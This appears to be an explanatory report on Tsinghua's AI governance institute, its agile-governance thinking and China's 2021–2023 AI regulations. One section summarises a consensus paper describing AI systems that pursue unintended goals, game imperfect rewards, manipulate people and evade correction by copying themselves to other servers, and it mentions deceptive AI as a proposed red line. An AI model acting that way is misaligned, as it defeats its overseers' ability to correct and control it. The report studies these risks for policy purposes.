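# Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and its response to ChatGPT, 2022 to 2023

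## The institute and its ideas before ChatGPT

The Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) is a policy research institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its researchers study how governments, companies and international bodies should govern artificial intelligence, within China and internationally. Its dean, Xue Lan, is a public policy scholar who also chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance. The institute was two and a half years old when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By then China had issued binding rules on two uses of AI, and Xue and his colleagues had a view on how governments should regulate a technology that changes faster than the rules for it.

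Tsinghua approved the institute in April 2020. I-AIIG says its aims are to research the theory and policy of global AI governance, to increase Tsinghua's academic influence and "policy leadership", and to provide intellectual support for China's part in the field. It is a university institute, not a government office, but it exists partly to help China take part in international rule-making.

The institute had diplomats and senior computer scientists around it as well as policy scholars. Xue has two vice deans. One is Liang Zheng, who has written with him on AI governance. The other, according to I-AIIG's leadership list, is also deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a separate body that works on security and relations with the United States. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, was honorary dean in the institute's first year. The computer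 scientist and Turing Award winner Andrew Yao chairs the academic committee, and Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management (2024) lists Ya-Qin Zhang, who heads the university's institute for AI industry research, as a member of the committee.

The institute publishes annual reports, research reports, books, journal papers and a newsletter, and runs a lecture series. Matt Sheehan studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), he described the institute's reports on how other countries govern algorithms as sophisticated, and noted that they made recommendations for China.

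The institute also hosts a yearly International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, which first met on 18 December 2020 with support from the United Nations Development Programme. Tsinghua University's report of the opening lists five keynote speakers: two from the United Nations system and one each from the Chinese ministries of science and technology, foreign affairs, and industry and information technology. None came from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator that was about to write the country's AI rules. Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also spoke. He had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group best known for warning about catastrophic risks from technology, so the institute was giving a platform to people with that concern two years before ChatGPT. But the university's report mentions other concerns, namely the balance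 of benefits and risks in AI tools used during the COVID-19 pandemic, such as contact tracing and facial recognition, and the danger of AI creating new social divides.

### Xue Lan

Xue came to AI from studying science policy and emergencies. Born in Beijing in 1959, he took a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, taught at George Washington University and joined Tsinghua in 1996. From 2000 to 2018 he was in turn associate dean, executive associate dean and dean of its School of Public Policy and Management. He now also runs Schwarzman College, Tsinghua's master's programme for students from around the world. I-AIIG's profile, *XUE Lan*, lists his fields as innovation policy, crisis management and global governance, and he has co-written books on how China responds to emergencies. His remarks on AI seem to reflect his research on crises, in which officials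 must act before the facts are in.

Xue Lan has several connections to the government, some much more important than others. Caixin's *Xue Lan 薛澜*, a 2024 speaker biography, lists him as a Counsellor of the State Council (China's cabinet), which is an advisory post. The Org's *Xue Lan*, a business directory entry and so a weaker source, adds that he belongs to the State Council's expert group on emergency management. He also convenes a State Council panel on public administration, but this role is less relevant here than it sounds because the panel evaluates an academic discipline and does not make policy.

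Xue's post most directly related to AI is chair of the national expert committee on the governance of new-generation AI. The State Council's AI development plan of July 2017 had called for such a body, and the lecture slides *Ethical A.I. in China* (2022) date Xue's appointment as its head to 15 February 2019. The committee has ties to the Ministry of Science and Technology. It issued eight principles for "responsible" AI in June 2019 and, in September 2021, a set of ethical norms under which humans should keep control over AI and bear ultimate responsibility for it. Neither document was binding, and neither came from I-AIIG, which was founded ten months after the principles were issued.

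### Agile governance

The last of the eight principles of 2019 was "agile governance", which means regulating a fast-changing technology with flexible tools that the government revises often, rather than with one fixed set of rules. A committee that Xue chaired had brought the idea into official Chinese vocabulary before Tsinghua set up the institute, and I-AIIG's scholars then developed it.

Two journal articles from 2022 were part of that effort. Jiang Lidan and Xue wrote in the *Journal of Public Management* on the challenges facing China's governance of new-generation AI and the "paradigm change" they required. Later that year, Pang Zhenjing, Xue and Liang Zheng published an article on the "cognitive logic" of AI governance in a journal on the management of science and technology. Both are cited in *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* (2024), a joint draft by I-AIIG and Alibaba on global AI governance and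 China's approach to it. Both titles use the word paradigm (范式), which suggests a complaint about the method of regulating as well as about gaps in the rules.

Xue explained the complaint in a 2026 interview with Kaiser Kuo for *Agile Governance*, an episode of the Sinica podcast. Regulators ordinarily study a problem thoroughly, review all the evidence and draft something comprehensive, which then goes through expert and stakeholder review and due process. By the time they finish, the AI they set out to regulate has changed. Xue wants regulators to start by changing their mindset. They should move fast, without trying to be comprehensive or accurate about everything, and work with companies as partners instead of playing cat and mouse with them. Their tools should be light. Xue conceded that "agile" and "governance" make an odd pair, since governance suggests something formal and slow.

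Xue gave that interview after more than three years of chatbots, so it is a good guide to the reasoning but poor evidence of what worried him in 2022. Work from the time is better evidence. In *应对不确定性挑战* ("Dealing with Challenges of Uncertainty"), which appeared on 10 January 2023, Jia Kai, Zhao Jing and Fu Hongyu set out a theory of agile governance for algorithms. It was not an I-AIIG paper, but Jia and Zhao later wrote with Xue on the same subject. They presented agile governance as a "third way" between leaving companies to regulate themselves and conventional regulation. They argued that neither of the older approaches copes with three features of algorithms: all parties' shared ignorance about them, the vagueness of the goals regulation should serve, and the dependence of outcomes on relationships among those involved. They proposed that the parties learn together, review one another's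 work as scientists do, and revise rules in response to feedback.

Their three cases were the risk from synthetic media, fairness in algorithms that predict criminal behaviour, and responsibility for what recommendation algorithms show people. These cases give a fair idea of the risks this school of thought was considering. All three concern narrow systems already in use, and the harm in each falls on particular people or on public information.

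*中国式治理现代化视域下的人工智能治理* (2023), a paper on AI governance as a part of China's modernization, is more hopeful still. Zhang Hui and Zeng Xiong, both affiliated with I-AIIG, wrote it with Liu Peng. They sent it to a journal in October 2022 and revised it on 3 November, just before ChatGPT's release. They defined AI governance as a process in which government, society and the market jointly promote the research, production and use of AI and apply it to raise human welfare. The definition does not mention risk.

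Some people around Xue had thought about control before ChatGPT. The eight principles of 2019 included "secure and controllable", and the norms of 2021 required that AI stay under human control. But these were general requirements for all AI, and they did not single out the most capable general-purpose systems, now usually called frontier AI, as a separate danger. In a speech of April 2024, which Geopolitechs published in English, Xue asked whether artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can do) might one day become uncontrollable and threaten human survival. He said many experts had begun to pay close attention to that question when ChatGPT arrived at the end of 2022.

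### How China makes AI rules

An idea published in a Chinese policy journal may be far from becoming a regulation. Sheehan describes the process as a "policy funnel" with four layers. The first is real-world roots, meaning a change in technology, business or society that creates a problem. The second is the ideology of the Communist Party and its leader, Xi Jinping, which determines whether the change counts as a problem and of what kind. The third is the "world of ideas", where scholars, think tanks, journalists, AI scientists and company lobbyists argue over solutions. The fourth is the party and state bureaucracies, which turn some of those proposals into rules. Proposals move back and forth between the layers, and Sheehan found that most of the work on AI rules had taken place in the lower two.

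In Sheehan's account, Xi had set a general direction on AI and left the details to others, contrary to a common assumption abroad that he decides everything important. The debate was also unusually open by Chinese standards, perhaps because the questions were technical and new and no ministry yet had established interests to defend. Still, no participant could press for something that contradicted Xi's stated wishes.

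Academics enter mainly at the third layer, where Sheehan places I-AIIG and, by name, Xue and Liang. They can also contribute when the CAC drafts a regulation, since it often calls on outside experts, many of them from think tanks under other ministries. The CAC had reason to want the help, because when its officials first met AI companies to discuss their algorithms, they reportedly understood so little of the technical detail that the companies' staff resorted to metaphors.

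It is harder to say how much of this applied to I-AIIG before ChatGPT. Sheehan names the institute among the think tanks that feed into rule-making, but does not trace any particular clause of the early rules to it. Xue's national committee was tied to the Ministry of Science and Technology, which signed neither of the two binding regulations that China issued in 2021 and 2022. His official position therefore put him close to the writing of principles, but not obviously to the CAC, which wrote the rules.

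### The rules of 2021 and 2022

The first of the two regulations covers recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which posts, products or news items a user sees. The CAC published a draft in August 2021 and signed the final text with three other agencies on 31 December. It took effect on 1 March 2022. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), Sheehan dates its origins to 2017, when the party turned against the news app Toutiao, whose algorithm chose stories for each reader and so weakened the party's control over what the public read. Much of the text therefore deals with content. Companies must "actively transmit positive energy" and be able to adjust lists of trending topics manually. Users gained the right to turn recommendations off and to ask for an explanation when an algorithm seriously affects their interests.

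The same regulation contains the clearest early example of scholarship shaping a rule. Chinese sociologists had studied how delivery apps pressure their riders. A magazine article based on that research spread widely in 2020 and caused a public outcry, and within about a year the regulation required companies to protect the pay and rest of workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm. The findings reached the regulator through journalists and public anger rather than through scholars advising it.

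The regulation also created the algorithm registry, a government database. Companies must report to it how they train and use any algorithm that can sway public opinion, and must assess the algorithm's security themselves. Later regulations reused the registry, so the CAC did not have to build a new tool each time.

"Deep synthesis", the subject of the second regulation, is a Chinese term for using AI to generate or alter text, images, sound and video. Officials were originally worried about deepfakes, particularly face-swapping videos. The technology company Tencent promoted the blander term "deep synthesis", and regulators adopted it. The CAC released a draft in January 2022, and on 25 November it signed the final rules with the ministries of industry and public security, to take effect on 10 January 2023. Providers must review what users ask for and what the system produces, keep out "fake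 news", put a digital watermark in all generated content, and add a visible label where the public might otherwise be misled.

The two regulations look agile in one respect, because each covers a limited group of applications and the CAC issues another when it finds one inadequate. Sheehan reports that regulators accept the resulting confusion for companies in order to keep up with the technology, which is close to Xue's reasoning. The similarity does not show that they took the method from him, and compulsory registration, security assessments and censorship duties are not light tools.

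OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, five days after the signing of the deep synthesis rules, soon tested this approach. On paper the rules already covered machine-written text, but they were written with faked faces and voices in mind, for which a label makes sense, and dealt only with services provided over the internet. The CAC judged them inadequate for large language models and began work on what became the Interim Measures of 2023.

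## ChatGPT and China's generative AI rules, December 2022 to August 2023

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT to users in mainland China, though some got round the restriction and discussion of the chatbot spread quickly. Pekingnology's *Chinese views on ChatGPT and Baidu's upcoming alternative*, an early newsletter article, mentions a Nikkei Asia report that regulators had told Tencent, Alibaba and other large companies not to give people access to ChatGPT, but does not confirm it. Chinese companies hurried to build their own models. As Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* explains, these models were general-purpose, whereas earlier machine learning systems had each done a specific task. This was a problem for the CAC, which had been writing a separate regulation for each group of applications.

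Liang Zheng, vice dean of I-AIIG, wrote with He Jiang about ChatGPT's significance, uses and governance problems in the sixth issue of *China Development Observation* for 2023. The institute gave a broader view of large language models in 2024, in a joint draft with Alibaba on global AI governance. I-AIIG and Alibaba wrote that AI was close to a qualitative change after sixty years of development, and that the breakthrough in language models made it possible to move from specialised to general AI. They expected AI to transform industry, work, education and research, and perhaps the balance of power between countries. They also mentioned shared challenges of ethics, order and security. The draft is a poor guide to how the institute saw ChatGPT in its first months, because it was written more than a year after the chatbot's release and Alibaba had its own models to promote.

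On 31 May 2023 CISS, Tsinghua's security centre, also held a seminar on the security and governance of generative AI. Tsinghua CISS's *The 66th Security and Strategy Seminar* (2023) lists speakers from the AI companies Baidu and iFLYTEK, and participants from two military universities. Those attending worried that more autonomous AI would bring more uncertainty, and wanted government and companies to coordinate on computing power. Liang was in Munich on 29 June and 3 July, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Liang Zheng Visits TUM's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), for talks that covered China's AI governance and the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal. The institute's news pages from that summer also mention a youth forum on how generative AI would shape the future. The seminar and the Munich visit both came after the CAC had approved its new rules.

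### From the draft to the Interim Measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published a draft of the measures on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. It approved the measures at a meeting on 23 May. The order printed with the CAC's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) is dated 10 July and names the heads of seven agencies: the CAC, the state planning commission, the broadcasting regulator, and the ministries of education, science and technology, industry and information technology, and public security. The agencies published the Interim Measures on 13 July, and the rules took effect on 15 August.

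The generative AI rules took three months to go from draft to publication, compared with four months for the CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms and ten for those on deep synthesis. The final text still differs a great deal from the draft, which Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
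|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | Coverage unclear | Exempt, if the organisation offers no generative AI service to the public in China |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Accuracy of output | Output must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make output more accurate and reliable |
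| Unlawful output | Filter it, and prevent a repeat within three months by retraining or similar means | Stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no three-month deadline |
| Users' identity | Users must give their real identity | No such rule in the Measures |
| Security assessment | Required before any service to the public | Required for services able to sway public opinion or mobilise people |
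| Fine where no other law sets a penalty | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None, though the authorities can suspend the service |

The changes on training data and accuracy mattered most to anyone building a chatbot. Language models are trained on text and images from millions of websites, and their output is sometimes fluent but false. Three days before the final text came out, Sheehan wrote that the draft's standard for training data was potentially impossible to meet and that the accuracy of output was an unsolved technical problem. A company could have taken every reasonable precaution and still broken the draft rule the first time its chatbot produced a false claim, whereas the final text requires the company to show that it made an effort.

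The copyright provision changed less. The draft barred training data that contained infringing content. Under the final text, providers must not infringe other people's intellectual property rights, which leaves open whether training a model on a copyrighted book is infringement. Song (2023), a lawyer commenting on the draft in May, had already identified that question, along with the scope of the rules, misinformation and privacy.

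The fine was at most about $14,500 at the exchange rate of the time, too small to matter much to Baidu or Alibaba. Even with the fine removed, penalties under the laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information still apply. Where those laws set no penalty, the authorities can warn a company and order it to correct the fault. If it refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service, which was always a bigger threat than the fine to a company with a popular chatbot.

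The political controls remained at least as strict. Providers must still uphold "core socialist values", and the list of prohibited content gained entries on endangering national security and damaging the country's image. The final version dropped the draft's vague ban on content that might upset the economic or social order, but added "undermining social stability" to the list. It also gave providers duties the draft had not spelled out, such as keeping records of users' illegal activity and reporting it. A new article lets the CAC have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules.

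Kawashima's (2025) study of how China balances regulation and innovation, *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, describes the revision as an abrupt turn from heavy control towards concern for innovation. That is a fair description of the technical duties. For the content rules, The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* is more accurate in concluding that the main purpose was still to assert control.

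### A model used only by staff

To illustrate the change of scope, suppose an insurance company in Shanghai sets up a language model to summarise claims for its employees, and customers cannot use it.

Whether the draft covered this insurer depended on how one read a single sentence. In the translation by Huang and colleagues, the rules apply to the research, development and use of generative AI products, and also to the provision of services to the public. That reading covers the insurer, which uses such a product. But the Chinese sentence has no "and" at that point. It could equally mean that the rules apply to those who develop or use generative AI in order to serve the public, and so would not cover the insurer.

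The rest of the draft did not settle the matter, because it defined a provider as anyone who uses generative AI to provide services such as chat or text generation, without adding "to the public". A cautious legal department could therefore have concluded that the insurer was a provider to its own staff, responsible for the accuracy of every summary and required to verify every user's identity. The insurer would not have needed a security assessment, which the draft required only before offering a service to the public.

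The final text removes the doubt by exempting companies, research institutes and other bodies that develop or apply generative AI without offering such services to the public in China. The Measures therefore don't cover the insurer, whether it built the model or bought it, although the laws on data and personal information still govern what it does with the claims. If it later puts the same model on its website to answer customers' questions, the Measures apply.

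Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, thought the exemption for internal use would ease the worries of many companies that wanted to use generative AI to make their staff more efficient. They also thought the exemption for research greatly reduced the burden on those still developing a model.

### Tolerant, prudent, classified and graded

The final text also adds to the draft the principle that the state is to apply "inclusive, prudent and classified and graded supervision" to generative AI services. "Inclusive", which can also be translated as "tolerant", means giving a new kind of service room to develop. "Classified and graded" means sorting services by type and level, so that the authorities can be stricter with some than with others. The Measures do not define the classes or grades, and the relevant ministries are left to write those rules for their own fields.

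The new principle came with a new chapter on promoting the technology, under which the state encourages companies to share computing power, opens more public data for training, and supports Chinese-made chips and software. The draft had only a short article on promotion. The agencies also added the law on scientific and technological progress to the laws on which the rules are based.

Duan and colleagues suggested that the idea of grading might have come from the EU's draft AI Act, which sorts AI systems by how much risk they pose. They saw an advantage in leaving the details open, because generative AI has so many uses that a basic regulation needs some flexibility. Ministries and standards bodies could then add stricter rules for particular industries or high-risk services. This argument is close to Xue Lan's case for agile governance, but the lawyers reached it through the EU's draft and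 were explaining rules that were already final.

### Did the institute influence the rules?

The strongest evidence of influence would be a comment from I-AIIG on the draft, dated before the CAC approved the rules on 23 May, that asked for changes the CAC then made. No such comment has come to light, though someone at the institute may have sent one. Liang and He's article gives an issue number but no day of publication, so it may have appeared after the approval. By 23 May, the institute's circle had certainly published its general case for agile governance, including the two journal articles of 2022.

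Some of the changes fit the case for agile governance well. The CAC finished the rules in three months, replaced duties to guarantee results with duties to make an effort, and put "interim" in the title. But the theory does not explain the more specific changes, such as those on real-name registration for chatbot users and the three-month deadline for retraining a model.

Han Kun Law Offices (2023), which published an article-by-article comparison of the April draft and the final rules, noted that it had made suggestions on the draft. Duan and colleagues credit feedback from industry and the public for much of the loosening, and describe the three-month deadline as widely disputed. They also give practical reasons for particular changes. Real-name registration, for instance, made less sense for a service in which users talk to a machine than for one in which they publish to each other, and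 it was hard to enforce when a company supplied its model through another company's software.

China Policy's *juggling inhibition and incentive in AI* reports that many experts also suggested improvements to the draft. Sheehan found an unusually active debate, in public workshops, academic articles and corporate lobbying, over how to control content without crushing a young industry. Because so many people asked for roughly the same thing, agreement between the final text and I-AIIG's ideas is weak evidence that the ideas came from I-AIIG.

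The scholars are also hard to separate neatly from the companies. Fu Hongyu set out the theory of agile governance for algorithms with Jia Kai and Zhao Jing in January 2023. He appears to be the Alibaba expert of the same name in AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI. I-AIIG itself later wrote with Alibaba. When a scholar and a company agree that rules should be light and easy to revise, either may have persuaded the other, or they may have developed the view together.

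Xue could also have given advice privately, since ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, says he frequently advises the government. The Ministry of Science and Technology, which has ties to his national expert committee, signed the Interim Measures after taking no part in the two earlier regulations. Sheehan had expected the ministry to become more important as rules began to cover how companies train models. Xue therefore had a plausible route to the drafters that he had lacked in 2021 and 2022. Nothing public shows that he used it, and the ministry had its own reasons to want research exempted, since research is one of its concerns.

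Sheehan's account includes I-AIIG in the debate but does not describe it as helping to draft the rules. He singles out the China Academy for Information and Communication Technology as particularly influential. That think tank works under the industry ministry, and its experts have worked closely with the CAC on AI governance.

Another possible explanation for the softer text, which doesn't depend on the influence of scholars or lobbyists, is that China's leaders wanted growth and competitive technology companies. Yuxuan Jia and Zichen Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, pointed out that the rules appeared a day after Premier Li Qiang publicly showed support for large technology companies. His words cannot have changed the text, because the agencies had signed it two days before he spoke. But they may reflect a change in the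 leadership's attitude that had reached the CAC in the spring. If so, the CAC was already receptive to arguments for a lighter approach, whether from I-AIIG or anyone else.

### Explaining the rules afterwards

The clearest public comment from an I-AIIG leader on the Interim Measures came after the measures took effect. *Providing China's Solution to Generative AI Governance* (Gong, 2023), published in *Science and Technology Daily* on 30 August, reported Liang's view that they reflected a change in governance, with regulators adopting a more flexible method to deal with the unpredictable effects of powerful generative AI.

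Liang spoke as deputy director of the China Institute for Science and Technology Policy, another Tsinghua centre. He holds posts at both institutes, according to a 2024 interview with CGTN, the international channel of China's state broadcaster, but the article did not present his remark as I-AIIG's position. He did not claim credit for the change. In the same article, Yin Ximing of the Beijing Institute of Technology made a similar point at greater length, arguing that administrative reform cannot keep up with a technology that improves so fast and that the government would now work with companies on the problems. By August 2023, scholars outside Xue's circle were describing the rules in much the same terms.

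The phrase "classified and graded" still needed to be spelled out. Xue discussed classified supervision in a March 2024 paper with Jia Kai and Zhao Jing. The term had been in the official text for eight months by then, so the paper is one of the explanations that followed the rules and is not evidence of who put the term there. In their joint draft of the same year, I-AIIG and Alibaba wrote that China had reached a basic consensus and a framework for governing generative AI after more than a year of exploration, and that the framework would keep changing as models gained new abilities and uses.

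### The Measures in 2026

Three years later, China has added to the Interim Measures but has not replaced them with a general AI law. In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would begin preparing a draft of such a law, and The China Project expected a first version in late 2024. Instead, the government has put AI provisions into existing laws. In October 2025 it added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article provides for state support for research, better ethics guidelines and closer monitoring of risk, but according to AI Safety in China, it places no new binding obligations on developers.

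The regulators have also continued to write separate rules for particular uses. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin discuss new interim measures for AI services that imitate human companionship. The worry is that users will become emotionally dependent on these services. Dong and Wang find some of the measures' definitions unclear and want providers assessed for risk in advance. Support for continuing to regulate this way extends well beyond Tsinghua. Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (May 2026) advises lawmakers to move fast in small steps, since the wider effects of a new technology may take ten years to appear.

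## Growing attention to the risks of frontier AI

The Interim Measures contain no provision for a future system that its developers cannot control. In October 2023, three months after the agencies published the Measures, Xue Lan co-wrote a paper warning of that danger.

The paper was *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. Its first two authors, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, had shared a Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's language models. On 20 May 2024 the journal *Science* published a revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. Four of its 25 authors worked in mainland China: Xue, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Gao Qiqi, a political scientist in Shanghai. Only Xue gave I-AIIG as his affiliation, although Yao and Zhang belong to the institute's academic committee.

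### The argument of the consensus paper

Bengio and colleagues first argued that AI was advancing quickly. Companies were racing to build AI that could match or exceed people at most mental work, and investment in training the leading models was tripling every year. Chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective each year and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these trends increased effective computing power roughly tenfold a year. The large companies had enough cash to make their training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger, and AI was already helping to write software and design chips, which could speed up progress further. Bengio and colleagues thought AI could outperform people across many critical fields within that decade or the next, though they did not claim to know when.

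Frontier AI systems could help criminals and terrorists operate on a large scale. A government or company that controlled them could use them for surveillance, automated warfare and propaganda tailored to each person.

Developers could lose control of an AI system if it learned to pursue a goal that nobody intended. They train systems by rewarding certain results, but the reward rarely captures everything they want, so a system may learn to meet the literal specification and miss its purpose. Training also can't cover every situation that the system will meet later. If a system with an unintended goal could also plan, manipulate people and break into computers, it might evade attempts to correct it, for instance by copying itself to servers around the world as computer worms do.

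People might also hand over control to AI without a struggle. Where AI is faster and cheaper than staff, a company that pays people to check the AI's decisions may lose out to a competitor that doesn't, and armies and governments face similar pressure. The worst outcome considered was human extinction.

The evidence that AI was progressing rapidly was stronger than the evidence about its consequences. The authors acknowledged that researchers had seen some of the failures they warned about, such as an AI system taking control of its own reward, only in theory or in laboratory experiments. They argued for acting anyway, on the grounds that preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early.

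### What it asked of companies and governments

The paper cited estimates that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety. It called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. It also called for better ways to supervise systems that can produce false but convincing answers, to understand how models work inside, and to test for dangerous capabilities. Existing tests could sometimes detect a dangerous capability but could not rule one out, because it might appear in a slightly different setting or after further training.

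Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) reports that Zhang, one of the Chinese co-authors, soon proposed a lower figure, calling in late November 2023 for 10 per cent of capital to go to safety. He may have chosen an amount he thought companies would accept. Still, signing a paper with so many authors does not commit each of them, including Xue, to every number in it.

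Chinese public funding for AI safety was far below a third. *The State of AI Safety in China*, a survey for Concordia AI (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024), reports that the national science foundation invited its first projects on aligning AI with human values. One programme was worth 3 million yuan (about $400,000), and only part of it concerned safety.

The paper asked governments to monitor the development of the most powerful models, protect whistleblowers and require companies to report incidents. It also asked them to be ready to license exceptionally capable systems, restrict what those systems may do, and halt development if worrying capabilities appear. Until such rules exist, the paper said, companies should make "if-then" commitments, which set out the safety measures they will take if a model reaches a particular dangerous capability.

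Some of the paper's proposals are close to agile governance. It called for regulators who can act quickly and warned against inflexible laws that soon go out of date. It proposed rules that would tighten automatically when AI reached certain milestones, relax if progress slowed, and leave small, predictable models largely alone. But for frontier AI, Xue had also endorsed licences, legal liability and the power to stop a project, which are heavier tools than he usually recommends.

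The *Science* version kept the main argument and the demand for a third of budgets, but went further on enforcement. It called for outside auditors to have access to advanced systems from the start of development, where the October text had called for regulators to have access before release. It also added "safety cases", in which a developer must show, with evidence others can check, that its plans keep the risks within acceptable limits.

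### The draft on best practices

I-AIIG co-wrote a draft report, "Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety", with Concordia AI, Shanghai AI Lab's AI governance centre and Tsinghua's Foundation Model Research Center. Concordia AI released it at a forum in Hong Kong on 9 December 2023. The draft, written in Chinese for developers of frontier models, lists practices they could adopt and discusses relevant policies in China and abroad. Concordia AI's announcement does not name any of the practices.

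Concordia AI was gathering comments from experts on the report and planned to release a public version in 2024, but it seems not to have done so. Zhou and colleagues, writing for Concordia AI five months later, mention another report it had co-written, on open-source models, but not this one.

The draft is better evidence about the institute than the consensus paper is, because I-AIIG signed the draft as an organisation. It is less clear how much the institute contributed. Concordia AI may well have led the work, since it exists partly to promote work of this kind, chaired the session and released the report.

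Zhou and colleagues reviewed what three Chinese developers, Shanghai AI Lab, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek, had disclosed about the safety of their latest models. All three described efforts to make models follow human intentions or avoid harmful content, but none reported testing for frontier risks. However, researchers at Shanghai AI Lab had published a test with questions on biological and chemical harms.

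### Xue's speech of April 2024

In a speech on 1 April 2024, translated by Geopolitechs, Xue said that in 2020 some technical experts had thought it too early to discuss governing AI, and that "we weren't as concerned" about the risks of artificial general intelligence. Because of ChatGPT, he said, the experts he wrote the *Science* paper with came to believe that such AI might arrive much sooner than they had expected.

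He sorted the risks by level. Discrimination, misinformation and loss of privacy affect individuals. Changes in employment and income affect society, and military uses of AI affect national security. He placed loss of control and the threat to human survival above all these.

When he turned to China, though, he spoke mostly about the country falling behind. He said it had more than 130 large language models, but many were foreign open-source models in a new "shell". Developers were short of computing power and good data, and the gap with the United States had widened.

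Xue's recommendations that spring were also milder than the paper's. At the China Development Forum, he said that officials and companies each lack information the other needs, and that preventing misuse of AI costs much more than misusing it. He called for more safety research and suggested that AI companies learn from self-regulation in civil aviation and nuclear power. Bengio and colleagues also took aviation as a model, but for its safety cases, which governments would assess against limits they had set. Xue may want both, with companies acting first while governments build expertise. The paper treats if-then commitments in much the same way.

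### The paper with Alibaba

The draft that I-AIIG and Alibaba circulated for comment in 2024 is more informative about the institute's staff. Two I-AIIG researchers, Sheng Shuyang and Wang Jingyu, wrote it with two people from Alibaba. Both vice deans, Liang Zheng and Xiao Qian, reviewed it. Xue did not write or review it, although it cites several of his articles and the *Science* paper.

I-AIIG and Alibaba give prominence to frontier risk. They write that countries agree that frontier AI poses enormous potential risks, and that preventing loss of control and misuse has become the central international issue. On misuse, they are mainly concerned about military applications and use by terrorists and extremists.

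They use "loss of control" more narrowly than Bengio and his co-authors did. They attribute it to technical defects in systems that people do not fully understand, and they worry especially about large models connected to the physical world through cars and robots. They accept that the results could be catastrophic and impossible to trace, but they do not discuss an AI system that pursues its own goals or resists correction. They come closest when they briefly mention "red lines" proposed by other experts, one of which is deceptive behaviour by AI.

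The two papers differ on when to act. Bengio and colleagues hold that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation". I-AIIG and Alibaba warn that hype about AI can lead regulators to treat possible risks as if they had already arrived, and so to regulate too much and too early. They believe that only further development can solve the risks that development brings, and that failing to develop is the greatest risk. Their proposals include a United Nations scientific panel like the one on climate change, and channels for countries to share information about risks and coordinate in an emergency, neither of which would place a binding duty on developers.

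Alibaba had an obvious commercial interest in this position, and the draft includes a box promoting the performance of its models. But the emphasis on development was not limited to companies. According to Zhou and colleagues, China's minister of science and technology, Yin Hejun, had called for better AI governance based on the idea that "development is the greatest security". The institute's researchers could have reached the same conclusion without Alibaba, so its co-authorship is a better explanation for the draft's tone than for its argument.

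### A shared view or the concern of a few people?

There may have been no real change. The principles that Xue's national committee issued in 2019 were meant both to promote the development of AI and to keep it controllable, and official Chinese policy gives equal weight to development and security. On this reading, the consensus paper emphasised one half of that balance and the Alibaba draft the other. Xue's speech supports this interpretation, since he worried in it about both human survival and China's shortage of computing power.

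The two papers give opposite advice on whether to prepare for extreme risks before they appear. That makes it harder to strike a balance between them than if they differed only in emphasis.

The other reading is that only a few people held this concern. Zhou and colleagues attribute the agreement on red lines for AI to "a small but influential group" of Chinese experts in dialogue with foreign scholars. The signatories included Xue and Fu Ying, the institute's former honorary dean. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) likewise credit a group of leading thinkers with creating the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions launched in 2025.

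This fits the evidence from 2023 and 2024 better, though several of those few people held top positions at the institute or advised it. Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management published a Chinese translation of the *Science* paper a week after it came out, and introduced Yao, Zhang and Xue by their roles at I-AIIG. The university was evidently pleased to be associated with the paper. But publicising the paper does not amount to adopting its recommendations, and the Alibaba draft, which both vice deans had reviewed, adopted few of them. The draft on best practices is the main exception.

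### Statements from 2025 and 2026

The institute's own work has continued to focus more on development and practical governance than on catastrophic risks. Reports on its home page include a 2025 overview of "measurable" AI governance and a study of how countries could build and share AI infrastructure. The page also has a comment by Liang that in China "we define AI as an enabler to improve existing industry", and two interviews with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the consensus paper, one of which discusses the risk of human extinction.

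Its forum in Shanghai in July 2026 had a similar mixture. According to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026), Xue said that AI was advancing faster than the world's ability to govern it, and that the question was now how to govern it rather than whether to. He then presented a draft index that measures how well 92 countries turn computing power, data, talent and institutions into economic and social value. The index also covers their capacity to regulate.

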